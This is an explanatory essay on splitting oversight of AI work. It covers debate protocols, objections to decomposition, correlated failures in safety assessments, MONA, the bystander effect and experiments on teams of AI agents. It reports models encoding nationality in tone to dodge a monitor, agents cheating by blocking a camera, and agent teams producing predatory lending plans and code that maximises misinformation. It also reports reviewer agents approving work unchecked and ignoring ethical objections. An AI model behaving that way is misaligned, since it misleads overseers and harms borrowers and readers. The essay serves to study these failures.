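A judge could learn to distrust that style of argument, but Barnes and Christiano's debaters built less recognisable arguments for every physics question they studied. The debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and then repeats the process. A debater defending a wrong answer soon relies on many false subclaims without knowing which ones are false.

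Honest arguments can look the same. In two honest arguments about physics, the debaters had written out around thirty steps each and were less than halfway through. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side. If a debater says that there is probably a mistake somewhere but cannot find it, the judge cannot tell whether the argument is false or the debater is obstructing a true one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that overseers may be able to trust only arguments that are small enough to search for a mistake or robust enough to hold unless many steps are wrong.

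Prover-estimator debate uses robustness. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator states how likely each one is to be true, without having to identify the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. A person judges the last subclaim directly. The prover wins points for correctly naming the direction of an error, in proportion to the error's size. The points at stake grow each round, so an honest prover who exposes the estimator's error late in the debate still gains more points than it loses.

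In the ten-range example, the estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever range the prover picks is probably free of factors, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover splits that range into ten again, the next error is about 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little by lying, even though nobody has found the lie.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any estimator, and that for every dishonest prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's winnings low with a comparable amount of computation. This computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so the splits must be small. The proofs assume that the person is right about the final question and that an honest prover can answer all its own subclaims. The results hold on average over many questions, so the judge may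 still get a particular one wrong.

The most restrictive assumption is that the honest prover has a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. Suppose that a drug counts as effective when most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives ρ = 4. If an argument has 100 steps and needs all of them, ρ is 100. An error rate of 1% in each step could then make the conclusion wrong every time, if no two errors ever fell in the same argument. (An early version of the paper defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong, and three of the authors later found and fixed the error.)

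Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, simplify the game and prove a guarantee that holds for each question, not just on average. The opponent may check a subclaim at random or object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and a justified objection wins the debate. Suppose a debater says that two-thirds of 99 papers support a claim. If most of the 99 do not, the debater has miscounted at least a quarter of the supposedly supporting papers, so one random check has at least a one in four chance of finding a mistake. If the debater says that 50 of the 99 support the claim, one miscounted paper is enough to overturn the majority, and a random check may have only a one in fifty chance of finding it. The opponent can therefore object and win, even if 50 is the true count. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better if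 it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can only ask a person questions and record the answers.

These results are discouraging for emergent harm. Someone arguing piece by piece that the bank's plan does not discriminate would have to show that no piece interacts badly with any other. A single bad interaction would defeat the argument, so it is as fragile as the claim about 50 papers. The protocols would tend to reject it even if the plan were harmless. Rejecting a harmless plan is safer than approving a harmful one, but a scheme that rejects most large plans is not very useful. The bank might do better to price loans for thousands of imaginary borrowers under the whole plan and compare the groups, since a few errors would barely change the averages. But that would test the whole plan, and the work was split because nobody could judge the plan as a whole.

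### Wentworth's objection and the replies

All of these protocols start with a problem that someone has already split. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people generally cannot split hard problems well, and that anyone who has worked in a company has seen the evidence. He was stating his intuitions and was deliberately one-sided, and his argument drew long replies.

Wentworth compared the tree of assistants to an infinite bureaucracy. He argued that bureaucracies work badly because coordination is difficult, even though most officials are trying to help. He was answering supporters of the tree, who say it differs from a real bureaucracy because everyone in it is trying to help. A business contract shows the difficulty of coordination. The business owner knows what the business wants, and the lawyer knows the law. Both may be honest, but an owner who was also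 an expert in contracts would usually get a better one. Product designers and software engineers have the same difficulty. Businesses would gain a great deal from a general solution, but nobody has found a good one in centuries of trying.

He also pointed to another of Ought's experiments, in which people each worked on a programming puzzle for a few minutes and left notes for the next person. According to one participant, people spent their turns catching up and repeating earlier work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone.

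Wentworth agrees that production lines and competitive markets divide work successfully. But oversight needs more than some problems that split well. The subproblems must also split, and the whole result can fail if just one of them can't be split without losing something crucial.

A commenter who had designed devices in teams of about ten supported him. Team members constantly explained things to one another and came to understand much of each other's work. This mattered because the best way to solve a problem with a laser might be to change the algorithm, or to find out that the customer's requirement was not quite what they had thought. The commenter was sure that a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, would have failed. If that is right, people notice a problem between two pieces mainly when they have worked on both, which is hard to arrange when the work is split to keep each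 person's share small.

Other commenters thought the comparison with human institutions was misleading. Wei Dai observed that economists trace most of the inefficiency in organisations to conflicting interests. A tree of copies of one well-meaning person would have no such conflicts and almost unlimited free labour, so he saw no clear reason why the usual failures should carry over. Wentworth replied that people who share a goal still have to find out what the others know. He had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who mostly shared the same goals, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter described a shared house during the pandemic where people trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating infection rules. They saved most of that time by charging one another for each unit of risk, because everyone could then see from the price how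 much an outing would burden the others.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that designers of a tree of identical models need to work out an elaborate way of cooperating only once, whereas a human organisation has to train every member. Wentworth accepted this, and said that if so much depended on the way of cooperating, its supporters should be testing it on people. Shah also argued that a hundred rounds in which each agent can ask two subquestions would approximate an organisation of 2^100 agents. Wentworth was not persuaded that size would help, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Shah had predicted the failure on the programming puzzle, and would have been more hopeful if each person had had thirty minutes. The failure may therefore be better evidence about very short turns than about divided work in general.

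Wentworth also described a danger for the person at the top of the tree. Among a huge number of contributors, a few will send up messages that are persuasive but not correct, such as an announcement that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. The people in between choose what to pass on, so the most persuasive messages get furthest, even if everybody means well. A table of radio audiences would be less likely to reach the top.

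The participants in this exchange had measured little, and experience of offices is better evidence about human reviewers than about AI models. A model combining the pieces could read all four parts of the bank's plan in full and would not need the summaries. However, the overseer would then be relying on a model's judgment of the whole plan, which decomposition was supposed to make unnecessary. AI reviewers also sometimes approve work without checking it.

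### Ten findings that share an assumption

A person who combines pieces of work can reach a wrong conclusion even if every report is accurate and complete. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, explains how this could happen if AI agents take over AI safety research. In its example, agents study whether the next AI model is safe to deploy, and someone combines their findings into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the model is not covertly pursuing its own aims. Each finding may be correct and state its own uncertainty correctly, but the assessment will be far too confident if the uncertainties are linked and nobody allows for it.

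Suppose a safety assessment of a model rests on ten findings, any one of which would be enough to show that the model is safe. The assessment has no support only if all ten are wrong. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and this assumption has a 5% chance of being false. If it is false, every finding fails, so the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%, or 500 million times higher.

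Checking the findings separately could not reveal the difference. With the shared assumption, each finding still has a 10% chance of being wrong, about half from the assumption and half from its own mistakes. Ten reviewers with one report each would correctly write "10%" whether or not the findings shared an assumption. More research of the same kind would hardly help. The chance that two linked findings are both wrong is about 5.3%, and with eight more, the chance that all ten are wrong is 5.0%.

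Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such links. AI agents may share training data and the same underlying network, human reviewers may share biases, and a whole field may share methods and assumptions. Some links are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique. Others involve groups of papers in which no two are linked, so comparing reports in pairs would miss them. Links can also appear suddenly. If earlier papers rely on the assumption that models can't resist training in a certain way, and a new model learns to do so, those papers all become unreliable at once.

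The person combining the findings could ask every agent what it had assumed. This would expose the assumptions the agents know about, but the most dangerous ones may be so widely shared that no agent thinks to mention them. The person could instead rely on a few key papers, which would make the findings easier to combine but would mean trusting whoever selects the papers.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing schemes for dividing oversight do not deal with this problem. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways. They propose testing whether agents can forecast linked events, and having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can examine closely. Their paper contains no experiment, and nobody knows how strong these dependencies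 are in real safety research. But the problem can arise under ordinary conditions, because researchers in any field share assumptions.

Shared assumptions also tend to be nobody's responsibility. Each reviewer is responsible for one of the ten findings, and none is specifically responsible for an assumption behind all of them. A laboratory could assign one person to find and test such assumptions, but that person would need access to all the research and enough time to read it.

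### Removing the reward for harmful combinations

Training can push a model towards harmful combinations of steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns whichever series of steps earns the most total reward. It can therefore learn to take an innocent-looking step early on because that step lets it collect undeserved reward later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking. It defines the term as an undesired strategy that earns a high reward and includes at least two steps that are necessary together but insufficient separately. An overseer who approves steps one at a time would struggle to notice such a strategy.

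One of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments closely resembles the bank example. A language model read a loan application, rewrote it without the applicant's nationality, and then decided whether to lend from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, so the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, and used the difference when it made the decision.

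MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) removes the model's incentive to hide a hint in the rewritten application. The model receives its reward for each step immediately. That reward includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, but nothing that happens later adds to it. In the loan experiment, the model trained this way ignored nationality and scored about as well as is possible without using it.

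Farquhar and colleagues found a similar contrast when a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. Ordinary training produced correct but overly easy tests, and programs that passed them but did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests and higher on the thorough ones.

The method fails if approval depends on a step's outcome. In one version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the quality of that decision determined the approval the model received for its rewriting. The model soon learned to pass hints to the fixed copy. An overseer must therefore approve a step because it looks sensible in advance, so the method is limited by how well the overseer can foresee the step's effects.

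A further experiment gives some idea of what happens when that foresight is imperfect. In a simple grid world, an agent is meant to push one box into a hole, but it can score twice by blocking a camera with a box. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed from the project's published data that the agent cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training. Under MONA with ideal approval, it never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with approval from small trained classifiers, which are closer to what a real overseer might have. The best version still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

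An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. Heath also trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the cheating back.

Even when the overseer's approval is well judged, a model trained with MONA will not learn a strategy whose value the overseer cannot foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a system trained with MONA would be unlikely to find such a move. They considered the method probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. They developed it for much more capable systems,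 whose strategies people may be unable to judge.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, so Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step small enough for an overseer to judge accurately. It doesn't prevent harmful combinations that arise by accident either. The bank's plan, for example, would have discriminated even if no system had been rewarded for the result.

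## Why people check less carefully when others are checking too

The four reviewers in the bank example were conscientious, but real reviewers also choose how carefully to check. People who share a task often do less, or feel less responsible for it, than people who do it alone. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

Suppose Ana and Ben both review the same spreadsheet of loan prices. Ana may feel less responsible, because Ben would share the blame for any error they missed. She may expect Ben to catch whatever she overlooks. Or she may believe that her verdict won't decide the outcome, perhaps because the bank would find another reviewer to approve the prices.

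Relying on Ben can look sensible even if Ana cares only about the customers. Suppose she misses 40 errors in 100 when she skims and 10 when she checks carefully. If she works alone, careful checking stops 30 more errors. But if Ben independently catches 90% of errors, he would find 27 of those 30 anyway, so her careful checking stops only three more. Ben can reason the same way about Ana and skim too.

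Ana and Ben's checks overlap, whereas each of the bank's reviewers checked a piece nobody else would look at. Splitting up a task mostly creates separate checks like the bank's, but most experiments on shared responsibility concern overlapping ones.

### Bystanders to an emergency

The best-known experiments began as a response to 1964 newspaper reports that 38 people in New York had watched an attacker kill Kitty Genovese and had done nothing. Later researchers questioned this account, though the experiments do not depend on it being true. Barleben and O'Mahony write in *Bystander Effect* that it is unclear whether any neighbour heard her and failed to call for help.

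In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices each student heard were recordings, and one of the speakers seemed to have a severe epileptic seizure. Some students believed only they could hear it, and others believed one or four more people were listening. No student could find out what the others were doing.

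| Others apparently listening | Students tested | Reported the seizure before the voice stopped | Average time to report | Chance that nobody in such a group reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 15% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 14% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 16% |

The last column is a calculation that assumes group members decide independently. It shows that having more potential helpers almost exactly makes up for each one being less likely to help, but the victim would still have waited longer. After 45 seconds, about half of the students who thought they were alone had gone for help, and none of those who thought four others were listening had.

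Darley and Latané suggested that the students shared the responsibility and potential blame, and could also assume that someone else was already helping. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Those who thought others were listening said this had made no difference to them. If people notice the effect in themselves so poorly, asking reviewers whether they rely on their colleagues will not reveal much.

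The sample was small, but the finding about individuals has held up. Barleben and O'Mahony describe a 1981 review by Latané and Nida in which people helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. In *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), Fischer, Krueger and colleagues combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise them faster. A spreadsheet error is neither dangerous to the reviewer nor easy to recognise, so the effect may be stronger in checking than in such emergencies.

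In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so the victim usually got help even though most people did nothing. These findings are evidence against the popular conclusion that a crowd will leave a victim without help.

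Reviewers are more like the students on the intercom than these bystanders in the street, who could see the conflict and one another. A reviewer usually cannot tell whether a colleague has checked properly, and errors are easy to overlook.

### When one refusal changes nothing

A bystander who helps makes a difference whatever the others do. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested what happens when doing the right thing may have no effect. They offered 124 students a choice between €10 and the life of one mouse, and 46.0% took the money. Another 128 students chose in groups of eight. Each could take €10, but if even one member did, all eight of the group's mice would die. The share taking the money rose to 58.6%, and every group lost its mice. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, as the students learned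 afterwards.)

A student's choice was pivotal, meaning it decided the outcome, only if the other seven in the group all refused the money. Suppose a student puts the chance of this at 10%. Refusing then means giving up €10 for a 10% chance of saving the eight mice, which is worthwhile only to someone who values the mice at more than €100. As expected, students who thought they were less likely to be pivotal took the money more often, though some refused even when they were certain that refusing would change nothing.

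The difference between individuals and groups was only just statistically significant, but Falk and colleagues found a clearer one when they replaced the mice with donations to a children's cancer charity. Of the students deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups. When the students were unexpectedly asked to choose again, the share rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups and hardly changed among individuals. Many group members gave up after learning that someone had already prevented the donation.

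In another version, group members chose in turn and could see the earlier choices. About a third took the money while the donation was still intact. Once somebody had taken the money, about 95% of those who chose later did too.

All these students knew exactly what harm they were choosing, so the experiments concern willingness to refuse, not skill at spotting errors. Whether reviewers face the same temptation depends on the approval rule. If any one reviewer can block a plan, a rejection always has an effect. But if a developer can send a rejected piece to other reviewers until one approves it, a single lenient reviewer is enough to let the harm through, as one student was enough to kill the mice. A strict reviewer may then doubt that rejecting it would achieve anything. Falk and colleagues make the same point about bribery, since a citizen who can approach many officials needs to find only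 one who is corrupt.

### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before the first nurse gives it, but evidence for the benefit of this overlapping check is mixed. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that double-checking reduced the risk of omitted doses by 30%, but also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double checks lead to fewer errors than single checks. *Tackling medication errors* also calls the overall effectiveness of double-checking uncertain, despite one study that linked it to fewer errors.

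One reason is that the second check is seldom independent of the first. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, describes observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most, the first nurse influenced the second, for example when the first announced the dose and the second agreed. Researchers call these checks primed, and they did not significantly reduce errors.

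*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* shows how double-checking can become a formality on children's wards. Its observers called the second check "performative at best". Some nurses thought independent checks were pointless for familiar medicines, and one said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The wards also lacked the staff and time for independent checks.

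Diffusion of responsibility may be part of the explanation, but these studies do not isolate it. A nurse who feels fully responsible can still see the expected number on a blurred label after hearing a colleague say it. The hospital evidence therefore shows more clearly that two signatures do not guarantee two checks than why this happens. Most studies comparing single with double checks did not establish whether the double checks were independent, so they also provide little evidence about how well independent checks would work.

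### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

The argument for adding reviewers is that an error gets through only if all of them miss it. If Ana and Ben each miss 10% of errors, independently of each other, together they miss only 1%. But if each skims because the other is also checking, and so misses 40%, together they miss 16%, which is more than the 10% one careful reviewer would miss. These figures are illustrative, and no experiment has shown that a second reviewer raises miss rates that far.

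If each reviewer in a group is only slightly less careful, the group still misses fewer errors than one careful reviewer would alone. Two equally careless reviewers do worse than one who misses 10% of errors only if each misses more than about 32%, since 0.32 × 0.32 is roughly 0.1. For five reviewers, the threshold is 63%.

The threshold is much easier to reach when the checks are not independent. If Ana skims because Ben will look afterwards, she might miss 40% of the errors. If Ben then mostly trusts her approval and finds only one in ten of the errors she missed, together they would let through 36%, more than three times as many as Ana would have missed by working carefully alone. The record would still show two approvals for every piece of work.

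Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies the safety of nuclear weapons, argued in 2004 that redundancy, the use of backup safeguards, can make a dangerous system less safe in three ways. People may shirk because they know others are on guard. The backups may share a weakness or add complications that cause new failures. And an organisation that feels safer may take greater risks. For example, a developer might send reviewers more doubtful work because there are now two of them.

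Sagan was writing about guards at nuclear sites, where a backup guard can be the threat. If each guard has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrupt, and one corrupt guard is enough to let a thief in, five guards carry about five times the insider risk of one. More guards may still be worthwhile against an attack from outside. Sagan argues that an organisation has to estimate both effects and cannot assume that another layer always helps.

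### When each person does only a part

When each reviewer checks a different piece, nobody else catches the errors that reviewer misses. If four pieces contain one error each and every reviewer misses 10% of errors, there is a 34% chance that at least one gets through. If every reviewer misses 40%, the chance is 87%. But reviewers who know that nobody else will check their piece have less reason to relax, like the students who thought they alone could hear the seizure.

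This holds for errors inside a piece, but when harm comes from how the pieces combine, all the reviewers are bystanders again. Each can assume that whoever joins the pieces will check the whole. Engineers and steel fabricators made a similar assumption about each other before the Hyatt Regency walkways collapsed in Kansas City in 1981. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in teams of AI agents.

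In one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, people did different parts of a harmful task. In the standard version, an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the other person was an actor. Of 40 participants, 26 continued to the highest level. Milgram's *Obedience to Authority* (1974) describes a variant in which the participant only read out the questions and did other supporting work, while someone else, also an actor, pressed the switch. In this variant, 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end.

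At least three things could explain this result. Participants may have felt less answerable because somebody else performed the harmful act, as Milgram concluded. They also had less power, because the other person might have carried on without them, and they watched a seemingly ordinary volunteer comply. The variant had only 40 participants. Jerry Burger partly replicated the standard version in 2009, stopping at a much lower voltage for ethical reasons, but he did not test the subsidiary role. Gina Perry's work in Milgram's archives has since raised doubts about how closely the experimenters kept to their script and how many participants believed the shocks were real.

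Researchers have more recently studied the person who hands out the work. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants reported ten private die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others had a machine report for them. When they specified which number it should report for each roll, about 75% chose honest rules. When they picked example data to train it, about 50% picked honest data. When they only turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy.

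People asked for more cheating when they did not have to spell it out. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to a vague request feeling less wrong, because it lets people avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. The drop to 75% under explicit rules surprised them, because those participants had to write the dishonest instruction in full. A second experiment gave very similar results when participants could choose whether to delegate. However, the task was artificial and only a few cents were at stake.

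When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked human and machine assistants to cheat on the die rolls about equally often. In a further experiment on tax, the difference was small, with participants telling machines to declare 82.9% of income on average and people 85.0%. But the AI models were far more likely than people to carry out requests for complete cheating. People carried out roughly 25% to 40% of these requests, even though refusing cost them money, while the models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all long out of date, so current rates may be quite different.

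These findings apply both to the person who sets a divided task and to whoever carries out its parts. Someone who asks an AI system for "a plan to increase lending profits" has, in effect, turned a dial towards profit and left the methods to the system. An employee given an objectionable part of the work may refuse it. An organisation that gives that part to a compliant model instead loses this safeguard, though in a case like the bank's an employee might see nothing to refuse.

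### What makes people check more carefully

People can be much more likely to act when someone has given them the job. In 1975 the psychologist Thomas Moriarty staged thefts of a radio on a New York beach. About 95% of sunbathers tried to stop the thief when the owner had asked them to watch the belongings, compared with about 20% of those who had not been asked. The request made it clear whose job it was, without giving the sunbathers any new skill or information.

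Someone with a duty to oversee AI agents may not be able to see what is going wrong. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied the use of coding agents in a computational biology laboratory. They recommend assigning oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. Otherwise the assigned person becomes what researchers call a moral crumple zone, someone who is blamed for failures that other people shaped. They also warn that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent when almost everything they check is correct.

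Separate judgement addresses a different problem, which is that the first verdict can influence the second. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* recommends that the second nurse compare the medicine with the original order before learning what the first nurse concluded. Reviewers of AI work could likewise record their verdicts before any discussion. Multiplying their miss rates should then give a more reliable estimate of how often they all miss a problem, but only where their checks overlap. The bank's reviewers already judged separately and needed to hear from one another. They would do best to record a verdict on their own piece first and then discuss how the pieces fit together.

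Feedback on missed errors can counter complacency. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that people searching images missed far more targets when only 1% or 2% of the images contained one than when half did. Several attempts to correct this failed, but a series of short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback kept people alert even after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. The experiment shows that feedback can offset the effect of errors being rare, but because people searched alone, it doesn't show whether feedback can offset the effect of having colleagues who are also checking.

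Airports use a related method, adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and telling screeners when they miss one. An overseer could likewise plant faulty pieces among an AI system's work. But to give reviewers practice at finding emergent harm, the overseer would have to plant a set of pieces that are each acceptable alone but harmful together, and give the whole set to someone whose job is to compare them.

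## What happened when teams of AI agents divided the work

Nurses and students may be a poor guide to AI agents, which do not get tired and have no use for money. In 2026 researchers began to test teams of agents directly. Shen, Zhu and colleagues, from Anthropic and elsewhere, published *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* in April of that year and later revised it. They gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model, to see whether a team would behave as well as one agent does alone. Their main model was Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had trained to refuse harmful requests and to follow a published set of principles.

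### Twelve tasks with a conflict built in

In ten of the tasks, agents at a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client that wanted, for example, to raise a bank's lending profits, cut a company's workforce or sell more painkillers. Each request drew on a major US enforcement case. For the lending request, this was the case of Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle claims that it had charged minority borrowers higher rates and fees, much as the hypothetical bank's plan would have done.

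In the consultancy teams, separate agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and one agent wrote the final proposal. The single agent received the same request and a list of the same roles, and was told to imagine the consultancy's discussions before writing.

The other two tasks went to a software team. A project manager agent split each project into subtasks for coding agents, and the coding agents then approved one another's work. One task was to build a program that recommends 50 news articles, and the other was to build one that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Shen and colleagues designed both tasks so that no program could meet both the business goal and the ethical goal. In the news data, articles containing misinformation tended to attract more views, and in the hospital data, treating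 a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

The researchers scored the software by running it on new data. The business score was based on total views or average cost, and the ethics score on the share of misinformation among the recommended articles or the share of sepsis cases that the program missed. Seven language models from different companies rated the proposals from 1 to 7. The business ratings used criteria from consulting competitions, such as originality, savings and speed. The ethics ratings used eight questions adapted from Anthropic's principles, on matters such as discrimination, cruelty and privacy.

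Teams scored higher than single agents on business and lower on ethics. On the ten consultancy tasks, the average ethics gap was 2.92 points on the seven-point scale. Some of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals received nearly full marks for ethics. Among proposals that answered the client's request, the gap was still 2.27 points.

The marking scheme creates part of the conflict between the two scores. Its business criteria penalize any proposal that replaces the client's problem with a more ethical one, so an agent that declines the harmful part of a request will tend to lose business marks as it gains ethics marks. The teams' higher business scores may therefore reflect a greater willingness to do what the client asked more than better consulting.

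The ethics scores have better support. Shen and colleagues gave 74 of the proposals to people recruited online, without telling them which system had written each one. The raters judged what would happen if a company followed the proposal, so cautious wording alone did not raise its score. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72. The language models had given the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85. People and models agreed only moderately about individual proposals, and because only one person rated each, agreement between people could not be measured. The raters were also not experts in ethics. Still, both people and models scored the single agents' proposals much higher on average.

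The lending task produced one of the widest gaps between the single agent and the team. Shen, Zhu and colleagues give the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a short summary of the study, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. The single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. In one run, the single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed loans with clear terms instead. A team proposed finding customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000, encouraging them to keep refinancing, and using financial education events to find more. It also proposed paperwork for defending these practices to regulators.

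Here, unlike in the hypothetical bank example, anyone who read the client's request could see the danger. The request mentioned that lower-income households and certain minority communities brought in 3.2 times as much revenue per dollar lent, and that the bank worried about accusations of predatory lending. The harm therefore did not emerge only when the pieces were combined. The team's failure was closer to one of responsibility, since it had a warning and did not act on it.

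### Lost limits and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues read the agents' transcripts to find out why the teams did worse, and described two mechanisms. One was that dividing the task narrowed what each agent thought about. Managers wrote subtasks that left out the ethical limits on the whole task, and the agents that received them seldom put those limits back. Agents with broad roles in the consultancy raised concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, just did them. An agent working alone saw the whole problem and always considered the ethics explicitly.

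The same thing happened to the news program. Single agents mostly combined a language model's judgement with fixed safeguards, such as a rule against headlines in capital letters or articles from unverified sources. Teams almost always relied on the language model alone.

In one run of the news task, the limit on misinformation disappeared between the instructions and the code. The instructions allowed at most 5% misinformation among the recommended articles. One agent wrote in the README, the file that explains a program to its users, that the system should keep misinformation below 20%. Another agent wrote the ranking code, which gave each article a priority of 0.7m + 0.3c, where m is the article's misinformation score and c is a confidence score, and put the highest priorities first. With a confidence of 0.8, an article that is almost certainly false (m = 0.9) gets a priority of 0.87,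 while one that is probably true (m = 0.1) gets 0.31. The program therefore recommended the least reliable articles, and 88% of its choices were misinformation.

A single agent given the same task wrote a program that multiplied each article's expected popularity by 1 − 0.7r, where r is the risk of misinformation. An article with a risk of 0.9 kept 37% of its score. This program also broke the 5% limit, but only 20% of its choices were misinformation. The articles it chose attracted 2.7 million views, compared with 4.1 million for the team's program.

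The team's formula would suit a list of articles for human moderators to check first. A reviewer who saw only the ranking code and believed this was its purpose could reasonably have approved it. The README also looks responsible on its own. An assume-guarantee contract between the two pieces might have caught the mistake, because it would have had to state what the list was for. Running the finished program on a few articles already known to be false might also have caught it.

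In the other mechanism, agents that noticed a problem could not get the rest of the team to act on it. In the consultancy, some agents emailed ethical objections to colleagues, who ignored them and left the objectors out of later emails. Others added a warning or a compliance note to a harmful proposal when they could have rejected it. In one run of the news task, a coding agent devised a strategy that would maximise misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had already written a more balanced method but approved the strategy without mentioning the difference.

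Reviewers in the software teams tended to run the existing tests and then approve the work. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may make the other agents less careful, because each can assume that safety is somebody else's job. This resembles diffusion of responsibility in people, as when Ana relies on Ben. But Shen and colleagues chose these examples from many transcripts and did not count how often each kind of failure occurred, so the examples cannot show how much of the gap each kind explains.

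Agents can also fail to combine what they know in tasks that don't involve ethics. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test in which four agents discuss two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then vote. The facts all four share favour the wrong option, but each agent also has facts of its own, and these show which option is right. Groups of the model Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance, because the shared facts were misleading. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

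The test was deliberately difficult, and most real decisions are not set up to mislead. But it bears on whether divided work becomes safe when the agents can talk to each other, because these agents could talk freely and most groups still lost the decisive information in the discussion.

Anthropic also had large groups of agents build a computer game together. Agents running on older models often made conflicting changes to the same files and then abandoned them. Agents running on two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided such conflicts mainly by each keeping to its own files. This leaves few agents that know more than one part of the program and might notice a problem between parts. Agents running on a later model, Sonnet 5, shared files and still completed most of their changes.

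### Newer models and other companies' models

Better training might remove the gap if it came from weaknesses in one model, so Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. The table shows how far teams scored below single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
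| Consultancy (ten tasks) | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 |

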